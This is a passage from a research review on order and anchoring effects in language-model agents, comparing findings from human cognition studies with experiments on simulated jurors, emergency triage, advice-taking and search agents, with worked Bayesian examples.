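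If this interpretation is right, the models did the opposite of Qiao and Lagnado's participants, who showed recency when they judged a criminal case step by step. But the models in the two conditions have read the same evidence only by the end of the last round. At the end of the first round, they have read different items, so even a perfect reasoner would give different verdicts. When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the strongest third of the evidence and in 21.9% after the weakest third. Cheng and colleagues do not separate the rounds when they describe the difference in conviction rates, so much of it could come from the first two rounds.

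The sharp fall in convictions is even weaker evidence of primacy. A model that discounted later evidence would stay closer to its early conclusion, so its conviction rate should fall less than a Bayesian's. The table compares three readers who start at even odds and see three items that all support guilt, with likelihood ratios of 8, 2 and 1.25. The second reader reports the running average of the probabilities that each item would justify alone (0.89, 0.67 and 0.56). The third counts the first item in full and later items at half strength on the log-odds scale. In this table, the order gap compares the strongest-first and weakest-first orders.

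| Reader | Belief after each round, strongest first | Belief after each round, weakest first | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.89, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.56, 0.71, 0.95 | 0 |
| Averages the items | 0.89, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.70 | 0 |
| Counts later items at half strength | 0.89, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.83 | +0.93 |

Only the averaging reader becomes less sure of guilt when weak supporting evidence arrives, and this reader has no order effect. The reader with real primacy never becomes less sure, and its bias shows only in the difference between its final answers, 0.93 and 0.83.

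Averaging can also produce recency if the latest item counts most. A reader who always moved halfway from the current belief to the new item's value would end at 0.62 if the strongest item came first and 0.74 if it came last. So the same fall in belief could occur with recency or with no order effect.

The fall may also be correct, because some of the items count against guilt. In 1800, the court tried George Gowens for robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote. Griffiths testified that Gowens knocked her down and tore the note from her hand. An officer testified that she had been too drunk to attend a hearing that evening. If the evidence most favourable to conviction comes first, the officer's testimony will probably come late, and a good reasoner should then become less confident that Gowens was guilty.

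The models were also told that the prosecution was presenting the evidence, so the fall could be the weak evidence effect that Barnett and colleagues studied in people. A cleaner experiment would tell the models that the order is random and compare their final probabilities case by case. If those probabilities were still higher when the strongest evidence came first, that would indicate a primacy effect.

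#### Reordering points on a curve

In *Elicitation Matters*, Ge Lei and Samuel Cooper studied a task where no one has an interest in the outcome. They revealed points on an unknown curve to language models and, after each new point, asked them to predict its value elsewhere on the curve. They presented the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order, measuring how informative each point was by how much it reduced the uncertainty of a Gaussian process.

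The models' confidence fell at first and later recovered. It reached its lowest level sooner when the most informative points came first than when the least informative did, so the models stayed confident in their initial guess for longer in the second case. An agent that stopped reading early would be most at risk in that case, because it could stop while still confident in a poor guess.

Lei and Cooper note that each new point can only narrow the set of curves that fit all the data exactly, so they attribute the temporary loss of confidence to the model revising its beliefs. This loss is not necessarily an error, because a Bayesian can also become less certain after surprising evidence, as when the critical report about the supplier lowers a belief from 0.89 to 0.67.

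The clearer problem is that the same points could lead to different final predictions when presented in different orders. To call this primacy or recency, a researcher would have to check whether the final curves fit the early or late points better.

Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the others, midway through the sequence or late in it. Accuracy dropped abruptly, and it recovered least when the contradiction came late and few supporting points followed. Sarnoff's order-dependent participants similarly overreacted to a conflicting signal and recovered once another signal arrived. However, Lei and Cooper placed each contradictory point where the Gaussian process was already confident, so the midway and late sequences may have contained different contradictory points. This makes the comparison less strict than the one between the other orders.

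### One prompt or many turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared two ways of delivering the same evidence. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicted the next flip. In the multi-turn version, one flip arrived per turn, and the model's replies stayed in the conversation. In the single-turn version, each question came in a new prompt that listed all the flips so far.

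If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives this prediction:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, the answer is 16/22, or 0.73.

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions frequently moved too far toward 0 or 1. Some of the smaller models gave visibly different predictions for the same flips in the two formats. This difference shrank as models got larger, but the larger models' predictions were still poorly calibrated in both formats.

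Spreading evidence over many turns is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the larger models' errors. The format does contribute to the smaller models' errors, but the experiment can't show which part matters, because the multi-turn version both puts the flips in separate messages and adds the model's replies. A third version with separate messages but no replies would distinguish the two.

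Samanta and colleagues did not reorder the flips, so their results are not evidence for or against primacy or recency. But the correct prediction depends only on the number of heads and flips, so the task would work well for testing order effects. An experimenter could shuffle the 20 flips in the example many times and check whether the model's answer changed. Few tests with realistic documents have a right answer this easy to calculate.

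#### Taking part in the conversation

In another BayesBench task, models read about a personal dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They received the story in segments and predicted the community's verdict. When a model took part in a simulated conversation with the person telling the story, it favoured that person more than when it only observed the same evidence. In a medical task, taking part also made the models worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care.

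These effects are separate from order effects but could distort measurements of them. Suppose an experimenter compares an agent that reads all the supplier's documents in one prompt with an agent that receives them while exchanging messages with the supplier. The second agent might become more favourable to the supplier because of the conversation, even if the order of the documents had no influence. Both conditions should therefore give the agent the same role.

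#### Longer interactions

Recency effects over many turns are strongest when agents make repeated choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), agents based on GPT and Gemini models repeatedly chose between options and saw the payoffs. In tasks without rare events, how often they chose the better option depended strongly on the previous outcome and hardly at all on earlier ones. In one task, two rounds after the better option had paid more than the alternative, they chose it only 50% to 55% of the time, close to chance. People took a longer stretch of experience into account.

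However, an agent's choices may not show what it believes, because it might think one option is better and still try the other to learn more about it. Asking the agents in a copy of the conversation which option they thought paid more would show whether they had disregarded the earlier payoffs.

Updating also seems to get worse as an interaction goes on. The models tested on *AGM-Bench* tended to retain retracted information over repeated revisions, and the larger BayesBench models often became too confident over a long series of flips. But the amount of evidence grew along with the number of turns, so these results can't show that the turns themselves caused the errors. An experimenter could separate the two by delivering the same 20 flips in one message, in four messages of five flips, or in 20 messages of one. BayesBench comes closest to this design, and its results suggest that the number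 of turns matters less in larger models.

### When a new order produces new evidence

In realistic work, what an agent reads early can affect which documents exist later. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a series of medical consultations for a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether infections can trigger such symptoms.

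GPT-4o agents played the specialists, and their roles gave them different starting views. For example, the neurologist was sceptical of an infectious cause, while the rheumatologist found it plausible. The specialists added notes to a shared medical record. A paediatrician agent saw the child between blocks of specialist visits and again at the end. The researchers asked the paediatrician for its belief separately, so its answers did not enter the record.

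Moore and colleagues tried six orders of the neurology, psychiatry and rheumatology visits within a 16-visit sequence and averaged three runs for each score. The paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause generally rose over the visits but also depended on their order. Rheumatologists had the most influence when they came early, and neurologists had the least. The rheumatologists' own belief was higher when they followed neurologists than when they followed psychiatrists.

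The rheumatologists' influence resembles primacy, but the paediatrician did not see the same evidence in every order. Laboratory results entered the record only after an agent requested the test, so changing the order of specialists could change when results appeared, or whether they appeared. Later specialists could also read earlier notes. A rheumatologist's belief depended on who had come before, so the note the paediatrician read next probably did too.

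The experiment therefore measured how the order of consultations changed the whole investigation. This is useful for systems in which several agents share a record, but it does not show how the paediatrician weighted the notes.

The researchers' software can replay recorded visits and insert laboratory results directly, so it could separate the two effects. They could record every specialist's note once, fix the test results, and show the same notes to new paediatrician agents in all six orders. Any remaining difference in final belief would be an order effect. The test would need more than three runs per order to distinguish a small effect from noise. It should also use newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

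### Human predictions against the results

The table compares the predictions from research on people with the evidence on language models. A prediction counts as untested if the closest experiment changed the evidence along with its order, or tested something else.

| Prediction from research on people | Verdict | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after every item produce recency, while one final question produces primacy or no effect | Contradicted | Cekinmez and colleagues: many models, 2026 |
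| Complex evidence produces recency however often the question comes | Untested | Closest: Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four others, 2026 |
| Swapping the two sides matters less than scrambling each side's account | Untested | Closest: Cheng and colleagues, the same models, 2026 |
| Reordering strong and weak items that agree produces no effect, or recency | Untested | Closest: Igoe and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and others, October 2026 |
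| A critical document lowers the log-odds more when the current belief is strong | Untested | None |
| A conflicting document has more effect when it comes last | Untested | Closest: *Elicitation Matters*, Llama, GPT and Qwen models, May 2026 |
| A long series produces primacy | Contradicted, for repeated choices | *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*: GPT and Gemini agents, March 2025 |
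| A small average effect can hide a few large ones | Met | Igoe and colleagues: seven model versions, October 2026 |

The conclusion about when the agent is asked has at least one possible exception. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found a slight primacy effect in Llama-3.1-70B. This matches Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for a simple task with one final judgment, but misread documents could also explain it.

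Xiao and Yu's search agents showed much stronger primacy, but this isn't evidence for or against the human predictions, because those predictions assume that the agent knows the order carries no information.

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment that seems relevant to the story model, but they had told the models to react more strongly to evidence with many causal links. They selected evidence favourable to the prosecution and presented causally linked items either in the same round or in different rounds. Models convicted more often when the linked items came together, which mainly shows that they could follow the instruction. The same comparison without the instruction would be a good test of whether models give more weight to evidence that forms a story.

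The conclusion about long series also has some support from single prompts. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, more evidence shifted the effect toward recency, as in the experiments on nonprofessional investors. If sensitivity faded as evidence accumulated, the effect should shift toward primacy instead.

The prediction about averages held in the single-prompt test by Igoe and colleagues. Across the seven model versions, a finding had on average 0.22 decibans more effect in first position than in later ones. Two versions, the Ibis0 classifier and Qwen3 without reasoning, account for this difference. The other five averaged −0.04 decibans, almost no effect, and two of those five favoured later evidence. Someone who knew only the overall average would wrongly expect weak primacy from all seven.

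## Anchoring on opening information and on the agent's own answers

An agent may keep its first opinion after reading contrary evidence for three reasons. It may give extra weight to whatever it reads early, it may give one document the most weight because of its content, wherever that document appears, or it may stick to an answer it has already given. All three can look like anchoring, but they need different tests.

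### Move the item, delete it, or hide the answer

Suppose an agent first reads an allegation of fraud against the supplier and writes that the supplier looks unsound. It then reads four favourable reports and hardly changes its belief. An experimenter could rerun the case with the allegation at the end, without the allegation, or with the agent's first answer blanked out. The table shows how each change should affect the agent's final belief that the supplier is sound.

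| Cause | Allegation moved to the end | Allegation deleted | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early position | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Content of the allegation | No change | Rises | No change |
| Commitment to the first answer | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Moving the allegation to a later turn tests whether it dominates because of its content, since only then would it have the same effect in both places. The move can't show whether a change in effect comes from the allegation's position or from the agent's commitment to its own first answer, because an agent that reads a favourable report first will also give a favourable first answer and may then stick to it. Hiding the first answer from the agent separates these two explanations.

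Deleting the allegation tests whether it affects the agent's belief at all. If the belief stays low without it, the agent may distrust suppliers in general or ignore most of what it reads.

The causes can also occur together. If the order gap is +0.9 when the agent's answers stay in the context and +0.2 when the experimenter hides them, commitment accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9.

An agent can be right to let one document dominate its answer. Proven fraud, for example, should outweigh four good delivery records. To show that an agent gives a document too much weight, the experimenter needs to know the right answer or how strong the document is as evidence.

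### The chief complaint in emergency triage

In an emergency department, a triage nurse asks for the patient's main reason for coming (the chief complaint), takes measurements such as heart rate, and decides how urgently the patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models triage conversations and asked them to rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

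The main test used 425 conversations that language models generated from real hospital records. Each model judged every conversation at five points, starting with the first four turns, which contain the complaint, and ending with the whole conversation. Each judgment used a new prompt that did not show the model's earlier answers, so commitment to them can't explain the results.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 for chance agreement. The last three columns of the table show how the whole-conversation score changed when the researchers altered the conversation. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

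| Model | Full hospital record | Complaint only | Whole conversation | Complaint deleted | Complaint moved to end | Turns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.04* | −0.02 | −0.02 |
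| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.06* | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.09* | −0.03 | −0.02 |

No model scored detectably higher after reading beyond the complaint, and both Qwen models scored detectably lower. Scores were higher on a smaller set of 50 conversations written by clinicians, but the later turns made no detectable difference to them.

Position is an unlikely explanation, because moving the complaint to the end left every model's score about the same. Shuffling the turns lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.25 at the first of the five points, which Srirag and colleagues treat as evidence that the opening turns fix the decision. But shuffling also changes which four turns the model sees at that point, so the model has different evidence. The shuffled and original versions contain the same evidence only when the model sees the whole conversation, and shuffling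 had no detectable effect there.

The remaining explanation, content, is the one the researchers give, but the deletion test supports it only weakly. Without the complaint, three models lost 0.04 to 0.09 and the other three showed no detectable loss. Deleting blocks of later turns also made little difference to the final scores. The complaint is therefore enough for these models to reach roughly their usual score, but most of them can also reach it without the complaint. One reason may be that the later turns repeat much of the same information. When the researchers asked models to work out the complaint from the later turns alone, the answers were fairly close to the real complaint.

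Some order effects may also not show up in these scores. Kappa measures agreement with the correct levels across all patients, so shuffling could make some judgments better and others worse without changing the score. A more sensitive test would count how many patients received a different level after shuffling and compare that with how many did when the same order was run again.

#### The models' beliefs did move

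An anchored model's probabilities should stay about the same as it reads more. The researchers measured the probability that each of the four open-weight models assigned to the correct level at each point. This probability typically fell by a factor of two to six, depending on the model, from the end of the first four turns to the end of the conversation. The later turns therefore affected the models, making them less likely to give the right answer.

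This could happen if the models became more confident in the levels they had already favoured, including the wrong ones. They assigned most patients to level 2 or 3, and they agreed with each other more than with the correct answers. A model that puts nearly everyone in the middle of the scale will score about the same however much it reads, even if it doesn't overweight the complaint.

Reasoning didn't solve the problem. With the whole conversation in the prompt, all six models scored somewhat lower when the researchers switched reasoning on.

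#### Comparison with clinicians

Three clinicians judged 50 of the generated conversations and could answer or read on at each of the five points. They scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. Under the same rules, the models scored between 0.009 (Gemma-4-E4B) and 0.295 (Gemma-4-31B), with GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215.

The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models, which usually answered after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Answering too early can't explain the whole gap, because the models also scored poorly when they had to read everything. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information for a good judgment.

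Researchers have documented anchoring in emergency physicians too. These three clinicians used information the models failed to use, but the experiment did not test whether the order of that information affected them. Relying heavily on the complaint is partly correct, because the triage rules use it, together with the first measurements, to identify the most urgent patients.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

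Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of models' commitment to their own answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model then received advice that agreed with its first answer, opposed it, or was blank, and gave a final answer. The advice supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%.

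The important manipulation was whether the model could see its own first answer. The researchers left the answer in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Experimenters can't do this with people, because people remember what they said.

The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, switched to the other answer.

| Experiment | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
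|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, all advice | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Real cities, first answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Showing the model its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

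The experiment with invented cities is the closest to an agent reading documents. The prompt listed 400 cities and their latitudes, so the model did not have to rely on what it had learned in training. The commitment effect was about as large as with real cities.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that this is commitment rather than ordinary anchoring, in which the source of the starting value need not matter. The visible answer had no detectable effect when the researchers said it came from another model of similar size. Bayes' rule would suggest the reverse, because another model's answer might be based on different information, while the model's own answer gives it no new information.

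Simple copying does not explain the effect either. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could do perfectly. When the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was correct. The model was therefore checking the question again, but it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

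People show a similar choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first judgment. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapts human tests of this bias for 19 models and reports that language model agents can also favour their earlier choices.

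These findings make it more plausible that commitment to early answers lies behind the reversed position biases that Cekinmez and colleagues found.

### Overreacting to opposing advice

The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, so it should be 63% sure and keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Overreacting by that much would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

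Advice that agreed with the first answer moved the model's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so the model was not simply overweighting all advice.

A Bayesian should switch only when its confidence in its first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma usually switched, again with its first answer hidden.

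| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row shows the clearest error. The model usually gave up an answer it was 70% sure of when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed. On a question with two options, such an adviser is guessing, so its advice should have no effect.

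#### How the two tendencies coexist

It may seem contradictory that a model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed. But the two errors come from different parts of the prompt, and on the log-odds scale they can simply add up:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + boost from seeing its own answer + weight × advice

Suppose the boost is 1.5 and the model gives opposing advice 2.5 times its proper weight. The model starts 80% sure, and the adviser is again 70% accurate. The table compares this invented model with a Bayesian. The last column shows the average difference between Gemma's confidence and the Bayesian value in the actual experiment.

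| What the model sees | Bayesian | Invented model | Gemma's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden, no advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Answer visible, no advice | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.21 |
| Answer hidden, opposing advice | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Answer visible, opposing advice | 0.63 | 0.68 | +0.09 |

Like Gemma, the invented model is overconfident when nobody challenges it and underconfident when it is challenged without seeing its answer. When it is challenged and can see its answer, the two errors nearly cancel. Hiding an agent's first answer could therefore remove the overconfidence but leave the agent underconfident when challenged.

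The two tendencies push an agent reading documents in opposite directions. Commitment to early conclusions produces primacy, while overreaction to contradiction produces recency if the contradicting document comes late. The order gap could then be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which tendency is stronger.

The models in this experiment gave more weight to information that disagreed with their answers, whereas people often show confirmation bias, giving more weight to information that agrees with what they already believe. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to disagreement. If so, an agent may overreact less to a critical document, which gives reasons to doubt the supplier but doesn't tell the agent that its answer is wrong. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same fact once in a report and once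 as an objection to the agent's answer.

### Earlier verdicts on other cases

An agent might also judge many suppliers in one conversation. Its verdicts on the first nine should not affect its verdict on the tenth, unless they reveal something about the standard it should apply. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this on 12 models, using yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether online comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged the same items alone and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

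The headline result is an average shift of about five percentage points, which Temkit describes as a pull towards the answer that dominates the history. The detailed results point in a different direction:

| Earlier answers | Change in the chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 points |
| Evenly split | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points |

All three histories made "yes" more likely, and a history of mostly "no" had the largest effect. The five-point figure is smaller because it averages scores that count a move towards "yes" as positive in one condition and negative in the other two. One test comment was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" GPT-4.1 Nano called this comment inappropriate in all ten runs when judging it alone, but appropriate in all ten runs after ten earlier judgments that were mostly "no".

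Anchoring would have pulled the models towards the earlier verdicts, so it doesn't explain this shift. Most of the shift seems to come from having made any judgments at all. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift was much smaller in both models tested. The remaining difference of about six points between the mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories looks like a contrast effect. People can show contrast effects too, for example when an average applicant looks better after several poor ones, but the study did not test people on the same items.

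The study also varied where the one-sided judgments appeared in the history. Five judgments that were mostly "no" had about the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout it. The chance of "no" fell by 36 to 39 points on average across the two models tested. A history of 50 evenly split judgments lowered it by about as much, 30 points in one model and 45 in the other, for an average of about 38. The five one-sided judgments apparently added nothing, so moving them could not reveal primacy or recency.

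Temkit wrote the earlier answers in the main experiment, so the models were not defending conclusions they had reached themselves. In a follow-up, three models judged 21 items in one conversation with their own answers visible. The proportion of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% when the good items came first and the bad ones last, but an unbiased judge would do roughly the same. When good and bad items alternated, the answers showed no detectable drift. The study therefore gives a good reason to judge each supplier in a new conversation, but not evidence that agents defend their past verdicts.

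### Clarifications that arrive late

Sometimes an agent has to abandon its interpretation of the task. Suppose a user asks for help with a memo for a "review", and the agent assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch. The agent may add technical details but keep the polished tone it chose for the board.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested this with writing, planning and coding tasks. The model received the same information with the clarification first, with the ambiguous request first, or as a full request at once.

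| Model | Full request | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Success was 7 to 10 points lower when the ambiguous request came before the clarification than when it came after. A model that favoured the latest message should have done better with the clarification last, so the result looks more like primacy than recency, although Lin and colleagues don't rule out other effects of prompt position.

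They attribute the difference to early commitment. To check this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in each final answer. But these ratings did not always rise when the ambiguous request came first, so leftover assumptions may not explain the whole drop in success.

When the ambiguous request came first, coding tasks had more residue than writing tasks (an average score of 0.256 versus 0.125) and a lower success rate (24.4% versus 69.3%). The researchers suggest that an early assumption is harder to remove from code because other parts of the program depend on it. For example, if a program stores each customer's orders in the wrong format, every function that reads them may need to change. In coding tasks, models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4%.

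However, the coding tasks may just have been harder. To show that coding is more vulnerable to a late clarification, a study would need to compare coding and writing in both orders.

The researchers also told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured residue fell to zero. This fits the commitment explanation, but the test was small, and the instruction may also have worked by drawing attention to the clarification. A more direct test would be to delete any text the model wrote before the clarification. If that raised success to the level seen when the clarification comes first, the model's own words would be the likely cause of the earlier failures.

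The closest human parallel is belief perseverance, as in the 1975 experiment with invented test scores. In both cases, some of the mistake's effects remain even after a clear correction. But an agent's earlier work may still be in its context, where the agent can copy or patch it, while the people in the experiment had only their memories and the explanations they had formed.

### Do simulated jurors stick to first impressions?

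Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, reports what looks like another case of models sticking to an early opinion. Its benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented criminal cases. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and chose a verdict with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were equally severe in both conditions.

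Wu compares this with human jurors, citing an experiment in which about 66% to 75% of people did not change their first impression of a case. The percentages are similar, but they measure different things. Those people formed an opinion and then kept it, whereas the models made the two decisions separately, so they had no earlier verdict to keep when they read the defendant's statement.

The statement may also have deserved little weight. Both guilty and innocent defendants have reasons to deny a crime or express regret, so such a statement may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even useful evidence often leaves a verdict unchanged. For example, a juror who convicts whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.90 will still convict after a statement lowers it from 0.98 to 0.93.

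When the statement did matter, it often hurt the defendant. For 15 of the 20 models, verdicts were harsher on average with the statement than without it. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, and others complained of inconsistencies. The harsher verdicts resemble the weak evidence effect that Barnett and colleagues studied in people. If the case against the defendant had only made jurors ignore the defence, the statement would not have made verdicts harsher.

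JuryBench could still be a good test of all three causes of anchoring. An experimenter could test for position by putting the defendant's statement before the prosecution's evidence in half the cases. Deleting one item of evidence at a time would show whether a particular fact, such as fingerprints on a weapon, dominates the verdict. The experimenter could test for commitment by asking the agent for a verdict before the statement, then hiding that verdict from the agent in half the runs.

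## Agents that choose what to read next

In most experiments on order effects, the researcher chooses the evidence and every participant eventually sees all of it. A research agent chooses its own searches, and what it has already read affects those choices. Suppose an agent investigating the supplier first reads an allegation of fraud. It may then search for lawsuits and unhappy customers, and never look up the delivery records that an agent that started with a favourable document would have found. The two agents will have read different documents, so they could disagree even if both weighed every document correctly.

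The collection effect is a difference in final belief that arises because early documents changed which documents the agent read later. The weighting effect is a difference in final belief between two orders of the same documents. Only the weighting effect is strictly an order effect, but the collection effect can do as much damage. Reading more carefully won't fix the collection effect, because it can't supply the documents the agent didn't collect.

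A one-sided search can bias an agent's beliefs if the agent treats the results as a fair sample. An agent that searches for complaints will find some about almost any large company, so finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the agent allows for this, it will learn little from the search, but the search won't mislead it.

### Replaying the documents to a second agent

To separate the two effects, an experimenter can let one agent search freely and then show its documents to a second agent in shuffled order. The searching agent starts from the same two reports every time, with the favourable one first in half the runs and the critical one first in the other half. The experimenter saves every document it opens. New agents, which never see the searcher's notes, then judge each saved file in its original order and in many random orders. The results might look like this invented example:

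| Who judges the file | Favourable report first | Critical report first | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching agent | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| New agent, original order | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| New agent, shuffled order | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

Shuffling the documents removes any consistent advantage from their position, so the gap of 1.05 in the last row is the collection effect. Reading them in their original order adds about 0.45, which is the weighting effect. The remaining 0.5 or so comes from the searching agent's own notes, including any commitment to an earlier answer.

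Every file has to include both opening reports, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of missing reports. Searches that found nothing are also evidence. If the agent looked for lawsuits and found none, a reader who sees only the documents it opened will miss a point in the supplier's favour. But a list of the agent's queries could also reveal its suspicions, so the replay is worth running both with and without the list.

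An agent may search differently each time it runs, even from the same starting point. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, ran an agent five times on each question and measured how much its search queries overlapped, with 1 meaning identical queries. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On two other question sets, it was still above 0.54 in the third round. An experimenter therefore needs to know how much the files an agent collects differ between repeated runs with the same opening before attributing a difference to the opening.

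No published experiment seems to have run this design in full, but several have measured parts of it.

### How a first idea steers the search

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected that each number was two more than the last might try 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, any three increasing numbers. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits only the real rule.

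In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 model setups similar puzzles with up to 45 turns each. Every setup proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it, with 0.14 to 0.72 contradicting tests per fitting test. Setups that ran more contradicting tests tended to find the rule more often. The feedback was always accurate, so the bias came from how the setups chose evidence. Fitting tests can help by exposing a guess that is broader than the real rule, but the rules in this experiment were generally broad.

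Xiao and Yu traced the same problem through document searches. An agent in their fictional worlds could fail to retrieve the accurate document, retrieve it without opening it, or open it and still answer wrongly. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The models failed at different stages:

- GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved evidence for the right answer in 20.5% of runs, compared with 76% when the user suggested nothing. Its accuracy fell by 43.5 points.
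- Qwen3-Next still retrieved the evidence in 66% of runs, but opened it in only 25.5%, compared with 58% without the suggestion.
- MiniMax M2.5 retrieved the evidence as often as before and usually opened it. In 45% of the runs where it had opened the evidence, it gave the suggested wrong answer anyway.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so a wrong starting hypothesis does not distort every agent's search. GPT-5.6 Luna's result may also depend on the search tool, which matched keywords. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, up from 14%, and those queries returned documents about the wrong person. A tool that matched meaning might have returned a more balanced set of documents.

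The runs in which Xiao and Yu swapped the first two search results divide in a similar way. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the accurate document and in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. Its order effect therefore seems to come mostly from failing to collect evidence. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs where it had opened the accurate document, which suggests a problem with how it weighed the evidence. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose which documents to open.

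A record of fruitless searches can also keep an agent searching in the wrong direction. Xiao and Yu began some runs with a record of ten searches along a dead end, and others with an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs after the dead end and 87% after the neutral record. The difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models and absent in MiniMax. Whether the prompt attributed the searches to the agent or to another assistant made no detectable difference. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, a model's tendency to keep an answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. The dead-end effect may therefore come less from commitment than from a tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context.

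### A doctor who follows the opening complaint

In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), models question simulated patients who may have several illnesses at once. To find a second illness, a model has to look beyond the one the opening complaint suggests.

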